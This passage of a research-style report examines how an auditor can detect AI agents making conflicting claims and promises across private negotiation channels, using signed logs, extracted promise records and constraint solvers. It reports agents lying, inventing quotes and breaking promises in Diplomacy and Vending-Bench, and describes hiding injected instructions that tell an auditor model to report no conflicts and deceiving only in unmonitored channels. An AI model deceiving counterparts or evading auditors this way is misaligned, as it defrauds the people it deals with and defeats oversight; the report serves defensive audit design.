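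Other designs give the job to specialists. CTng assigns it to the organizations that already monitor the logs, and its prototype supports 32 monitors, up to 8 of which may be corrupt. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes witnesses, which add their signature to a log's tree head only if it is consistent with the heads they signed before. A user who requires witness signatures does not have to find other users to compare tree heads with.

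Chrome is moving logging into the certificates themselves. Clements (2026) confirmed in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that the browser will rely on a new format for certificates designed to resist quantum computers. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) proposed this format in *Merkle Tree Certificates*. Chrome also planned to let outside organizations test cosigners, which add their own signatures.

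Tulpa's *Witness Service*, the documentation of a small software project, applies the same idea to AI agents. An agent could keep two hash chains and show each counterpart a different history, so both sides of a conversation submit their records to one shared tree. On a platform that logs negotiations, each counterpart could similarly check that its own conversation is in the log and that it has the same signed tree head as the auditor.

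### Signed lies

A complete log of signed messages does not show that any of them is true. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to pay a refund and states that a person named Alice approved it. The signature lets the recipient verify who is asking, but not whether Alice approved the refund, because a lying agent "signs its own lie".

Ghosh's answer, Proof-Carrying Messages, attaches records that the agent did not make itself. A service that the agent cannot control logs the agent's tool calls and people's approvals in a Merkle tree. The recipient checks the claim against the attached records and grades it as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven.

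Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 were lies. The table shows how many lies got past different checks.

| What the recipient checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 712 |
| A signed card that identifies the agent | 712 |
| The sender's signature on the message, and whether it is a repeat | 682 |
| The logging service's signature on the message, but not the records | 643 |
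| The full protocol | 10 |

Checking the sender's signature caught only some repeated messages, because a lying sender can sign new lies. All ten lies that passed the full protocol used outdated evidence. For example, an agent cited a successful software test after the code had changed and the same test had failed. Ghosh chose the types of lies and built the rival checks from published specifications, so the results show what each check can catch but are little evidence of how often real agents lie successfully.

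The protocol would be of limited use against the lies in Vending-Bench. It covers four kinds of claim: that a software test passed, that a person approved an action, that the agent connected to a particular server, and that it wrote a particular file. All four concern past events, so the protocol cannot verify a promise. The sender also chooses which records to attach, so the records cannot prove that something did not happen.

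A buyer that tells a supplier "I order only from you" could attach genuine records of all its orders from that supplier and leave out its orders from everyone else. Comparing the buyer's channels with different suppliers can reveal the omission, because another supplier can produce a signed order from the buyer.

Proof-Carrying Messages also depend on the service that keeps the records. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a false claim could pass a tool's automatic check if it carried a valid proof from a compromised signer.

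Their experiments also suggest that language models can trust authenticated messages too much. When a message came with a verified identity and delegated authority, Claude became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose an action, such as a payment, based on a false claim. The increase was similar for true claims, so Claude was relying more on the messages without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. A separate experiment with verified identity alone found no consistent increase across three models. Still, a language-model auditor may believe a claim more readily because it knows for certain who made it.

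### The cost of missing channels

Signatures don't help with conversations the auditor never sees. Suppose the auditor sees each channel independently with probability *p*. The auditor can detect a conflict between statements in two channels only by seeing both, which has probability *p*². An auditor with access to half the channels would see only a quarter of such conflicts on average. If detecting a conflict requires seeing *k* channels, the probability is *p*ᵏ.

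| Channels needed | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 12% | 53% | 94% |

Catching the candidate who over-promised reward tokens to three voters takes access to three channels. Refuting an invented quote from unnamed distributors takes six if there are five distributors, because the auditor needs each distributor's channel and that of the vendor who heard the claim. To have a 90% chance of seeing a given conflict, the auditor needs access to about 95% of channels if the conflict involves two of them, and about 96.5% if it involves three.

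The odds improve if the speaker repeats the deception. Suppose that a buyer promises exclusivity for the same goods and months to five suppliers. Any two of the five promises conflict, so the auditor needs to see only two, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

At *p* = 0.5 this comes to 81%, compared with 25% if the buyer had made the promise to only two suppliers.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many conflicts the auditor has missed. If it sees half the channels and finds three conflicts that each took two channels to detect, the expected total is about 3 / 0.25 = 12, so it has missed about nine.

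These figures assume that channels go missing at random, but often they will not. Counterparts who benefit from a deception are less likely to cooperate, and a speaker that knows which channels the auditor reads may deceive only in the others. If every player except Germany had handed over its conversation in CICERO's game, the auditor would have had five of the six channels, and the formula would give a 69% chance of seeing a conflict between any two channels. But the auditor could not have seen the conflict between the promises to Germany and England, because Germany's channel would have been missing.

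### Limiting what the auditor reveals

Greater access makes the audit more reliable but exposes more private information, some of it legitimately secret. Suppliers who pooled their emails from a buyer could learn each other's prices and use them to collude, which would harm the buyer more than the lie they set out to find. Signatures make a leak more damaging, because a company will find it harder to deny writing a signed email than an unsigned one.

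One remedy is to have a neutral auditor read everything and report only conflicts. Chrome does something similar when it checks whether logs have recorded the certificates they promised to record. According to Educated Guesswork, under the default settings the browser picks a small share of its connections and queries Google to check whether it knows of the log's promise. Each query matches several possible promises, so Google cannot tell which one the browser is checking. The browser uploads the certificate and the website's name only if Google should have known of the promise but did not.

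Chrome can keep its query vague because it is looking for an exact match. But two promises can conflict without sharing a word, so someone has to read them to find the conflict. Tulpa's witness can't do this because it receives hashes and details such as the type of event, but never the messages. It could expose an agent that showed two people different histories, but not one that promised them both exclusivity.

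Even a report that says only that a conflict exists can also reveal private information. If the auditor tells a supplier that the buyer has promised exclusivity to someone else, the supplier learns that it has a rival, even if the report leaves out the rival's name and price. A supplier could also forge emails in which the buyer says it pays a certain price elsewhere, such as $1.00 per soda. By submitting emails with different prices and seeing which ones the auditor reports as conflicts, the supplier could find out what the buyer really pays. The auditor could prevent this by accepting only messages with the buyer's signature.

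The parties can also limit how much the auditor reads by handing over hashes first and opening individual messages when the auditor needs them. A plain hash gives a short message little protection, because anyone who suspects it contains only a price below $10 can hash all thousand possible prices and look for the match. Ghosh's protocol prevents this by mixing a long random number into each hash and revealing that number only when the agent opens the record.

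In that protocol, however, the agent decides which records to open. An agent that had made two incompatible promises could open the record of one and keep the other closed, which would defeat a search for conflicts. The auditor or the counterparts would have to choose which records to open instead.

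## Turning messages into records of claims and promises

An auditor who can open every message still has to find the ones that conflict. If a buyer tells one supplier "you're our only source in April" and another "put us down for 40 cases on the 12th", a search for matching words will not connect the two. Checking every pair by hand soon becomes impractical, since 200 statements make 19,900 pairs. One solution is to turn each statement into a record with fixed fields. A program can then group statements about the same goods and dates, even when their wording differs.

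### What a record contains

| Field | What it holds | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Who made the statement (for a reply, the counterpart) | A price that the agent asked for looks like one that the supplier offered |
| Recipient | Who received it | One promise repeated to one supplier looks like promises to two |
| Time | When the speaker sent it | The auditor cannot tell which promise came first |
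| Kind | Claim or promise | "I order only from you" and "I will order only from you" need different evidence |
| Content | The fact or action, in standard terms | "Sodas" and "cans" look like different goods |
| Condition | What must happen before a promise binds | A candidate who lost an election seems to owe rewards |
| Deadline or period | When the promise applies | The auditor checks a promise about next year against this week's orders |
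| Strength of wording | "Will", "hope to", "could" | A suggestion counts as a promise |
| Status | Whether the statement still stands, and who withdrew it and when | An openly announced change of plan looks like a conflict |
| Source passage | The exact words and the message they came from | Nobody can check the record |

Language models can fill in most of these fields. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that promise things they have no means of doing, such as sending a reminder later when they run only in response to a user's message. Their detector extracts every promise of later action from a reply and records the exact words, the action, who will perform it, what triggers it, any mention of time and a confidence score. The detector is not given the assistant's list of tools, so it extracts the same promises whether or not the assistant could keep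 them. An auditor can likewise give the extractor the messages from one channel without showing it what the speaker told anyone else.

The auditor also has to define a promise before extraction starts. Tang and colleagues exclude suggestions and statements of ability ("I can set reminders"). When they tested their detector on an existing set of everyday conversations, it flagged only 20% of the utterances labeled as commitments. They had expected a low figure because those labels also cover accepting an offer and actions within the conversation. In a negotiation, the auditor has to count accepting an offer as a promise to avoid missing every promise that consists of the word "agreed".

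The source passage matters because models make mistakes when they fill in the other fields. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, point out that a program could identify every inconsistent document and still be no help if it could not show the inconsistent sentences. Returning every sentence in the document would include the right ones but be no more helpful. They therefore measure both how much of the true evidence a method returns and how much of what it returns is evidence. They accept near matches because models do not always copy a sentence exactly. An auditor can be stricter and reject any record whose quoted passage does not appear in the original message.

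### A notation for promises

Researchers who design systems of interacting agents have a standard way to write a promise:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

It means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the outcome if the condition comes true. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) traces this approach to work by Munindar Singh in 1999 and by Pınar Yolum and Singh in 2002. In an audit, the debtor is the speaker and the creditor is the counterpart. A candidate's promise in the Hierarchical Game becomes

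C(candidate, voter 1, candidate wins, voter 1 receives 4 reward tokens).

An unconditional promise has "true" as its third argument, so a buyer's promise of exclusivity is C(buyer, supplier, true, buyer orders from nobody else). The notation does not cover claims. An invented quote, for example, commits nobody to anything, so its record needs only what the speaker asserted and when.

A commitment's status also changes over time. The table shows these changes for the candidate's promise, assuming the reward is due in the first round after the election.

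| Status | Usual technical term | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Created | The candidate makes the promise |
| Triggered | Detached | The candidate wins |
| Fulfilled | Discharged | The voter receives 4 tokens in the first round |
| Broken | Violated | The first round ends without the reward |
| Lapsed | Expired | The candidate loses |
| Cancelled | Cancelled | The candidate withdraws the promise |
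| Released | Released | The voter tells the candidate that it need not pay |

A program can work out most of these statuses from dated events. *Tosca* (2017) describes a merchant whose commitment begins with a price quote. The customer triggers it by paying within ten units of time, and the merchant fulfills it by shipping within five units of the payment. The commitment expires if the customer does not pay in time, and the merchant violates it if the customer pays but the merchant does not ship in time.

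Parties who deal with each other repeatedly create a new commitment each time. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) notes that several of these commitments can be open at once, so each record needs its own identifier. Otherwise a buyer's second order for 40 cases could be mistaken for a reminder about the first.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, use similar records for language-model agents that delegate work to each other. They give each commitment one of nine statuses and separate requested commitments, which bind nobody yet, from agreed ones. This distinction would have exposed Grok 4.7's false quote in Vending-Bench, because the wholesaler had not agreed to the price.

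Recording who withdrew a promise is especially important. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, simulated workplace chats in which an assistant makes a promise to a colleague, such as booking a room for Alice, and a later message cancels it. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone authorized by the operator's policy can release the assistant. In one experiment, five models kept their own ledgers of promises. Without a written rule about who could release a promise, they recorded an unauthorized release in 42% to 85% of the runs that tested for this. With the rule, the figure fell to 0% for gpt-6-luna and 1% for Qwen3.8-27B, but was still 68% for the much older Llama-3.1-8B.

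These models were tracking their own promises, but an auditor could make the same mistake and mark a promise as released while the counterpart was still relying on it. A real conflict would then be missing from the records. It is safer for the extractor to record who said what about the promise and leave a later step to decide whether those statements ended the promise.

### The Diplomacy promise tracker

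The closest existing system to this kind of extraction was built for the game Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) released software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including private negotiation. They also built a promise tracker and used it to measure how often four models broke promises. The conference version (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) gives the same results.

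The model under test played France, and the tracker covered eight games per model. It worked in two steps, each using OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. The first judge read France's messages from a turn and reported whether each contained a promise. If so, it quoted the promise, gave a confidence score between 0 and 1, marked the wording as conditional, specific or general, and assigned the promise to one of four types. The second judge used France's next set of orders to decide whether France had kept its promises. Attacking a partner, helping someone else's attack and failing to give promised help all counted as breaches.

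Mean betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models broke.

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: stay out of a conflict | 10.4 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Defense: protect or not attack the recipient | 18.9 | 34.1 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| Offense: attack someone together | 59.8 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
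| Support: back another player's unit | 65.8 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have limited them most, but simple mistakes probably explain part of the pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order at the right moment. In their main benchmark, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders.

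The reliability of the judges is also uncertain. Duffy and colleagues had three judges label the same 50 messages, and the judges agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judges' kappa was 0.5, which means they achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance agreement, which was about 68%. Two judges would agree that often if, for example, each labeled 80% of the messages as promises at random. All three judges were GPT-4o, run with different amounts of randomness, so they could have agreed on the same mistakes. The classifier that Seyedin and colleagues used for the Hierarchical Game had no human check either.

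*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) offers a better template. Three experts labeled the negotiation tactics in 128 Diplomacy messages, and the researchers compared several models' labels with the experts' labels. The models agreed with the experts more closely than crowd workers did, and did best when the prompt included written definitions and examples.

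The four players in the tracker's tests date from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the betrayal rates are weak evidence about current models. The tracker's design is still instructive, particularly its choice to keep only the promise with the highest confidence score when the first judge found several possible ones.

That is reasonable for estimating how often a model breaks its word, but it can discard evidence that a cross-check needs. In CICERO's game, the tracker might have kept France's plan with Germany and dropped its offer to England. It would then have compared the plan with France's orders and missed the conflict between the two promises. Ranking by confidence also favors plainly worded promises, so a speaker could hide a second promise by wording it vaguely.

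To adapt the tracker, an auditor should keep every promise along with its recipient and use the confidence score only to decide what to examine first. The auditor should also change the first judge's answer format, which has room for only one promise per message, although a message can contain several. The format labels a promise as conditional but has no separate field for the condition or the deadline. The second judge checks only the next orders, so it would judge a promise to help two turns from now too early.

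Keeping doubtful promises produces more false leads at first, but a later step can remove them. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find contradictions in workplace policies and contracts. Its first stage passes anything that might be a contradiction to a second, stricter stage. Only 9% to 36% of what it passes on is correct, but that includes 92% to 100% of the known contradictions.

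### From three messages to three records

Suppose a café's purchasing agent emails three coffee suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The last row of the table gives the invented emails, and the rows above it show the records.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Café's agent | Café's agent | Café's agent |
| Recipient | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
| Time | 20 March | 21 March | 21 March |
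| Kind | Promise | Promise | Promise |
| Content | Buy beans from nobody else | Order 40 kg of beans | Order 25 kg of beans |
| Condition | None | None | None |
| Deadline or period | Unclear: 20 March to 19 April, or 1 to 30 April | 27 March | 24 April |
| Strength of wording | Firm ("will") | Firm ("will") | Implied ("expect") |
| Status | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Source passage | "We will buy beans only from you for the coming month." | "We will order 40 kilos of beans from you on 27 March." | "Expect our order for 25 kilos of beans on 24 April." |

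"The coming month" could mean the month starting on the day of the email or the calendar month of April, and each reading produces a different conflict.

| Reading of "the coming month" | Birch's order on 27 March | Cedar's order on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March to 19 April | Conflicts with the promise to Alder | No conflict |
| 1 to 30 April | No conflict | Conflicts with the promise to Alder |

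If the auditor had only the emails to Alder and Birch, it would find a conflict on one reading of the phrase and none on the other. With all three emails, it can report a conflict without settling what the phrase meant, because the agent cannot keep its word on either reading. But the auditor will see this only if the first record contains both readings. An extractor that silently picked one would report a conflict with one supplier and none with the other.

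The extractor should therefore list each plausible reading without choosing one. Even careful human readers can settle on one interpretation and later change it, as Park and colleagues did when they revised their account of what CICERO offered England.

### One reading or several steps

Instead of building records, an auditor could give a language model all the conversations at once and ask it to find conflicts. This is much simpler to set up, and the model can use everything anyone said.

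| | One model reads everything | Extract from each conversation, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | All the text has to fit, and accuracy tends to fall as it grows | Each step reads one conversation or a few records |
| Missed links | The model can connect remarks across channels but may overlook pairs | The comparison cannot use anything that the records leave out |
| Leakage between channels | Every counterpart's private information is in front of the model when it writes its report | Each extractor reads one channel, and only the comparison step combines them |
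| Traceability | The model may give a verdict without the passages behind it | Each conflict leads back to particular records and messages |

Language models have had serious trouble comparing many pairs of items in a single reading. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave GPT-5 texts of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and asked it to list all the pairs of entries that met a given description. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of correct pairs that the model found with the share of its listed pairs that were correct. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly. Lack of space did not cause the low score, since the text took up only about an eighth of the 272,000 tokens that GPT-5 could read at once. It scored between 58 and 76 when it could write code to divide the text and pass the pieces to further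 model calls.

Longer inputs also make simpler tasks harder. In *Oolong* (2025), which tests whether models can combine information across a whole text, GPT-5's score fell from 86 at 8,000 tokens to 46 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91 to 62. Newer models may do better, but the number of pairs to compare still grows with the square of the number of statements.

Sami and colleagues tested how well models find contradictions in a single reading. They inserted conflicting clauses into real policies from a local government and a university, then asked models to find all the contradictions in each document. The models found more than 90% of them, but over 86% of what they reported was wrong. The test covered only contradictions within one document, which should be easier to find than those between two documents.

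Their own method, CLASH, first uses a model to add a sentence to each clause explaining what it covers and who it applies to. It also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one and uses it to help search for similar text. The search reduces the 1.5 million possible pairs in the local-government policies to about 31,000, which a small model screens. A stronger model then judges the remaining pairs, reading five clauses on either side of each.

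When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses in question, it found 81 of the 100 planted contradictions in the local-government policies and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the neighboring clauses, it found 76 and raised 5. An auditor should likewise reread the original messages before reporting a conflict, because the next sentence may contain an exception or a condition.

CLASH was much weaker at finding contradictions between documents than within them, which is a concern because every conflict between private channels spans two conversations. In the local-government policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The gap was smaller for the university, where they found 85% to 89% within a document and 74% to 83% between documents. Sami and colleagues had rewritten the clauses they planted in other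 documents to match the vocabulary there, and an agent might similarly adapt its wording to each counterpart. When GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected a pair, it had usually classified the two clauses as governing different situations.

There is little other evidence on this kind of search. *LegalWiz* (2025) notes that most earlier work on contradictions stayed within single documents. Planted contradictions may also differ from natural ones, although CLASH found five genuine conflicts that nobody had planted, three in the university's rules and two in a US federal agency's. None of these tests used negotiations, where the speaker may try to avoid detection.

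Such a speaker could also attack the auditor. In another of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, players inserted a fake administrator's command into their messages, which worked on Mistral Small in 31% of attempts. A speaker could hide a similar instruction in an email, telling any model that reads it to report no conflicts. If one model reads everything, the instruction could corrupt the whole audit. Using a separate extractor for each conversation limits the damage to the records from the conversation containing the instruction, provided that the comparison step does not follow instructions in the passages it checks.

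Separate extraction also keeps what a model reads in one channel from influencing how it interprets another. A model that has just read France's plot with Germany may be more likely to treat a lukewarm message to England as a firm promise. However, an extractor may not understand a reference to something outside its channel, such as "the same terms as your competitor". It should record the phrase verbatim and mark the reference as unresolved, so the comparison step can look for the missing terms.

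Extraction errors add to the losses from missing channels. An auditor that sees 90% of the channels and extracts 90% of the promises in them has a 66% chance of recording both promises in a conflicting pair, if the errors are independent. Also reading the messages directly in a single pass may recover some of the missing pairs, as long as the auditor traces each pair to its source passages before reporting it.

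## Finding promises that cannot all be kept

With the statements in records, the auditor can test any group of them for conflict. Each promise has an *allowed set*, which contains all the courses of action that would keep it. A course of action means everything the speaker does up to the last deadline, and only things the speaker is able to do count. If A₁ is the allowed set of the first promise, A₂ that of the second and so on, the promises conflict when no course of action lies in all the sets:

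A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ = ∅

The auditor likewise checks whether any state of the world would make every claim in a group true. If none would, the claims conflict. Suppose a seller privately tells each of three bidders that their bid is one of the two highest. Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three cannot be unless there is a tie.

A group of statements can also mix claims and promises. Suppose a seller tells one buyer that it has 50 cases left and promises 30 cases to each of two others. If the claim is true, the seller cannot keep both promises unless it restocks.

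Even a single promise can have an empty allowed set. For example, the assistants that Tang and colleagues studied promised reminders they had no way to send. An assistant with a reminder tool could keep the same promise, so the allowed set depends on the speaker's abilities as well as its words.

If the allowed sets overlap, the speaker could keep all its promises, but it may not intend to. The result also depends on what the auditor takes each promise to imply. On the later reading of CICERO's offer to England, for example, the test finds a conflict only if the records include the implied alliances as well as the moves.

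### Three kinds of conflict

Two promises directly contradict each other when one requires something the other rules out. In *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments*, Günay and Yolum (2011) give the example of renting one car to both Sally and Linus at the same time. If Sally gets the car on Monday, Linus can't have it that day, so no course of action keeps both promises.

Broken exclusivity involves a promise about what the speaker will *not* do. "We will buy beans only from you in April" rules out ordering beans from anyone else that month, so even one firm promise to order April beans from another supplier conflicts with it. In *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, Günay and Yolum look for similar clashes between obligations and prohibitions in the roles that an organization assigns to its agents.

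Two promises of exclusivity are a little harder to check. A buyer who promises to order "only from Alder" and "only from Birch" could technically keep both promises by ordering nothing. But each supplier would reasonably take the promise to mean that the buyer will order something. The record has to include that implied purchase, or a program will miss the conflict.

The third kind is exhausted resources, where the promises draw on the same limited supply, such as money, stock or working hours, and together need more than there is. Each promise may be reasonable on its own, and the promises may not mention each other or share any terms.

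### Ten tokens and three voters

In a simple case, an agent promises more than it will have to give. In the game that Seyedin and colleagues designed, the manager has 10 reward tokens to give. A candidate for manager who privately promises 4 tokens to each of three voters would, after winning, owe 12 in the first round.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the numbers of tokens that the three voters receive. The budget requires

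x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10,

and the promises require x₁ ≥ 4, x₂ ≥ 4 and x₃ ≥ 4. The table counts the ways of paying the three voters in whole tokens.

| Promises the manager has to keep | Minimum cost | Ways to pay the voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 286 |
| Any one | 4 | 84 |
| Any two | 8 | 10 |
| All three | 12 | 0 |

An auditor that compared the promises in pairs would find ten ways to keep each pair, so it would report no conflict. This kind of conflict, where the speaker could keep any two of three or more promises but not all of them, is called *joint infeasibility*.

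Each reward token adds 3 tokens to the recipient's earnings, so a promise of 4 tokens in extra earnings would take only 2 reward tokens to keep, and all three promises would take 6. An extractor that recorded "4 tokens" without specifying whether they were reward tokens or earnings could report a false conflict or miss a real one.

Checking pairs of promises is enough when each promise is a range for the same single number. Suppose a candidate tells one voter that it will ask everyone to contribute 8 to 12 tokens, tells a second 10 to 15, and tells a third 11 to 20. Each pair of ranges overlaps, and asking for 11 or 12 tokens would keep all three promises. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that if every pair of ranges on a line overlaps, all of them share at least one value, however many ranges there are. This guarantee no longer holds when the speaker has several quantities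 to choose, such as a separate reward for each voter.

### Collateral pledged to several lenders

Lenders can face the same problem when a company borrows against its assets. The company may legitimately pledge one asset to two lenders if the second knows that the first has a prior claim. But if it assures each lender that nobody else has a claim on the asset, its assurances conflict.

US prosecutors allege that Tricolor, a Texas company that sold and financed used cars, deceived its lenders for years, partly by pledging the same collateral more than once. By August 2025, the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion of real collateral, according to *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). Tricolor filed for bankruptcy that September.

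An auditor could have looked for the alleged double-pledging in two ways. It could have matched individual car loans across two lenders' lists to find any that appeared on both. Or it could have added up every lender's collateral and compared the total with what the company really had. This would reveal a shortfall without identifying any duplicates, but the auditor would need a reliable figure for the company's actual collateral, much as it needs to know the manager's budget.

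The total would not show what caused the shortfall. Prosecutors attribute the missing $800 million to both double-pledging and altered data that made near-worthless loans appear to meet lenders' requirements, but they do not say in their statement how much was due to each. Comparing lenders' lists could not expose a worthless loan that Tricolor had pledged only once.

In its civil case *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges that Tricolor broke a promise of exclusivity. According to the SEC, Tricolor told investors that the loans behind its bonds were free of other lenders' claims, when executives knew that many had been or would soon be double-pledged. If a loan had already been pledged to another lender, the statement was false when Tricolor made it. If the second pledge came later, the statement could have been literally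 true at the time, and an auditor would find the conflict only by also treating the statement as an assurance about the future.

Some of this remains unproven. Three former executives have pleaded guilty to fraud, but the founder, Daniel Chu, denies wrongdoing. National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026) reports that Chu pleaded not guilty to an expanded indictment in June 2026. The judge kept the October 19 trial date for the time being and asked both sides to reserve February 1, 2027, as a backup. Chu's lawyers argue that two of the cooperating executives are unreliable witnesses because they also admitted destroying records.

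### Searching every group of promises

An auditor would have to consider groups of every size to be sure of finding every set of promises that cannot all be kept. A list of *n* promises has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty set and single promises.

| Promises | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | About 1.1 trillion |

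The auditor can test the whole collection of promises at once. If the speaker can keep them all together, it can keep any smaller group of them too, so passing this single test rules out every conflict.

A constraint solver can carry out this test. The auditor lists the unknowns, the values each could take and the conditions they have to meet. In the token example, the unknowns are the three payments, each a whole number from 0 to 10, and the conditions are the budget and the promises. The solver eliminates whole ranges of values at a time until it either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. If x₁ and x₂ must both be at least 4, for example, x₃ can be at most 2, so the solver can rule out the third promise without trying any particular payments.

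Günay and Yolum developed this approach for agents that want to know whether they can honor their own commitments. Their 2011 method looked only for conflicting pairs, so it would have missed the problem with the candidate's third promise. In *Constraint satisfaction as a tool for modeling and checking feasibility* (2013), they instead asked whether an agent can fulfill a whole set of commitments together, and expressed this as a constraint satisfaction problem. The set can include commitments the agent is still considering, so an honest candidate could run the check before making a third promise. They proved that the method is sound and complete, which means that it accepts exactly the sets the agent can fulfill.

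An auditor can use the same method on somebody else's promises but usually knows less about the speaker's resources. If it doesn't know the candidate's budget, it can treat the budget as an unknown and use the solver to find the smallest one that would cover every promise. The answer, 12 tokens, is still useful to a voter who knows the rules of the game.

If 40 promises conflict, the auditor should narrow them down to a minimal conflicting group, from which removing any one promise would end the conflict, because the full list is not much help on its own. A simple way to find such a group is to leave out each promise in turn. If the remaining promises still conflict, the auditor discards the one it left out. Otherwise, it puts that promise back.

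Suppose the candidate promises 4 reward tokens each to voters 1, 2 and 3, promises 3 to voter 4, and assures voter 2 that it won't punish them. The rewards total 15 tokens.

| Promise left out | Tokens in the remaining promises | Do they still conflict? | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens to voter 1 | 11 | Yes | Discards it |
| 4 tokens to voter 2 | 7 | No | Puts it back |
| 4 tokens to voter 3 | 7 | No | Puts it back |
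| 3 tokens to voter 4 | 8 | No | Puts it back |
| No punishment for voter 2 | 11 | Yes | Discards it |

The result is the group of promises to voters 2, 3 and 4, which together require 11 tokens. Finding this group took six tests, one for the whole collection and one for each promise in it.

The order of the tests affects which group the auditor finds. Working up from the bottom of the table would have produced voters 1, 2 and 3 instead, and any three of the four reward promises conflict. A report that named only voters 2, 3 and 4 would wrongly reassure voter 1, so the auditor should also look for other minimal groups, although a large collection can contain too many to list.

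A solver can also find the largest number of promises the speaker could keep. In *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification*, Chalmers, Preece and colleagues studied agents that have to decide whether to take on new work when existing commitments occupy their resources for certain periods. Reification gives each condition a marker, 1 if a solution meets it and 0 if not. The solver can then look for the solution with the most 1s. The candidate could pay at most two of the four voters in full, and the auditor learns more about the scale of the problem from that number than from a list of groups of conflicting promises.

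### Combining a solver with a language model

A current language model can add three fours and compare the total with ten. It is less dependable at considering every combination of 40 promises with different deadlines, and if it reports no conflict, nobody can tell whether it considered them all. A solver's search covers every possibility in the problem the auditor described. When the solver finds that the speaker can keep every promise, it also produces an example of how, which anyone can check.

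The solver's weakness is that it uses only the facts and rules it receives. Unless someone states that two people cannot rent the same car at once, it will treat the promises to Sally and Linus as compatible. Günay and Yolum (2011) assume that this knowledge is already available, but in a negotiation by email, supplying it is much of the work. A language model already has much of it and can often flag "our only source" and "your order will be our biggest yet" for a closer look.

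Background knowledge can also be wrong. In another of Günay and Yolum's examples, a merchant promises a customer delivery within a day of payment, while a delivery company promises the merchant delivery in three to five days. They conclude that the merchant will break its promise, but this follows only if the merchant has no faster way to deliver. Adding a rule that the merchant must use this company would make a possible problem look certain, and leaving out the company's delivery times would hide the problem.

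It makes sense to have the language model extract the promises and propose the background rules, such as the budget or the fact that one car can go to only one person at a time, and to leave the calculation to the solver. Someone checks those rules before the solver uses them, since a single mistake could affect every comparison. Once the solver finds a minimal conflicting group, a person or a model rereads the messages behind it before the auditor reports anything.

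This division has been put into practice, though not for auditing negotiations. Tang and colleagues use a language model to identify what each promise would require, then apply fixed rules to decide whether the assistant can keep it. For instance, acting at a later time requires a scheduling or reminder tool, and remembering something in a later session requires a way to store it. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) leaves questions of resources and timing to domain models and constraint solvers, and does not let a language model assume a favorable answer when a fact is unknown. Its controlled experiments used finite worlds with set parameters, where a solver or simulation could calculate what was feasible. According to the paper, open environments need models built for the domain.

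The auditor can treat unclear wording as an unknown, just like a missing fact. For the café's promise about "the coming month", the solver can search for a reading of the phrase and a set of actions that together keep every promise. It would find none, which means the promises conflict under every reading. If one reading did allow the café to keep every promise, the auditor could report only a possible conflict.

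### Promises that change over time

Promises may not conflict if they can be kept at different times. Suppose the manager can spend 10 reward tokens in every round. Three promises of 4 tokens each conflict if all are due in the first round after the election. If they are due by the end of the second round, the manager can spend up to 20 tokens by then and keep all three.

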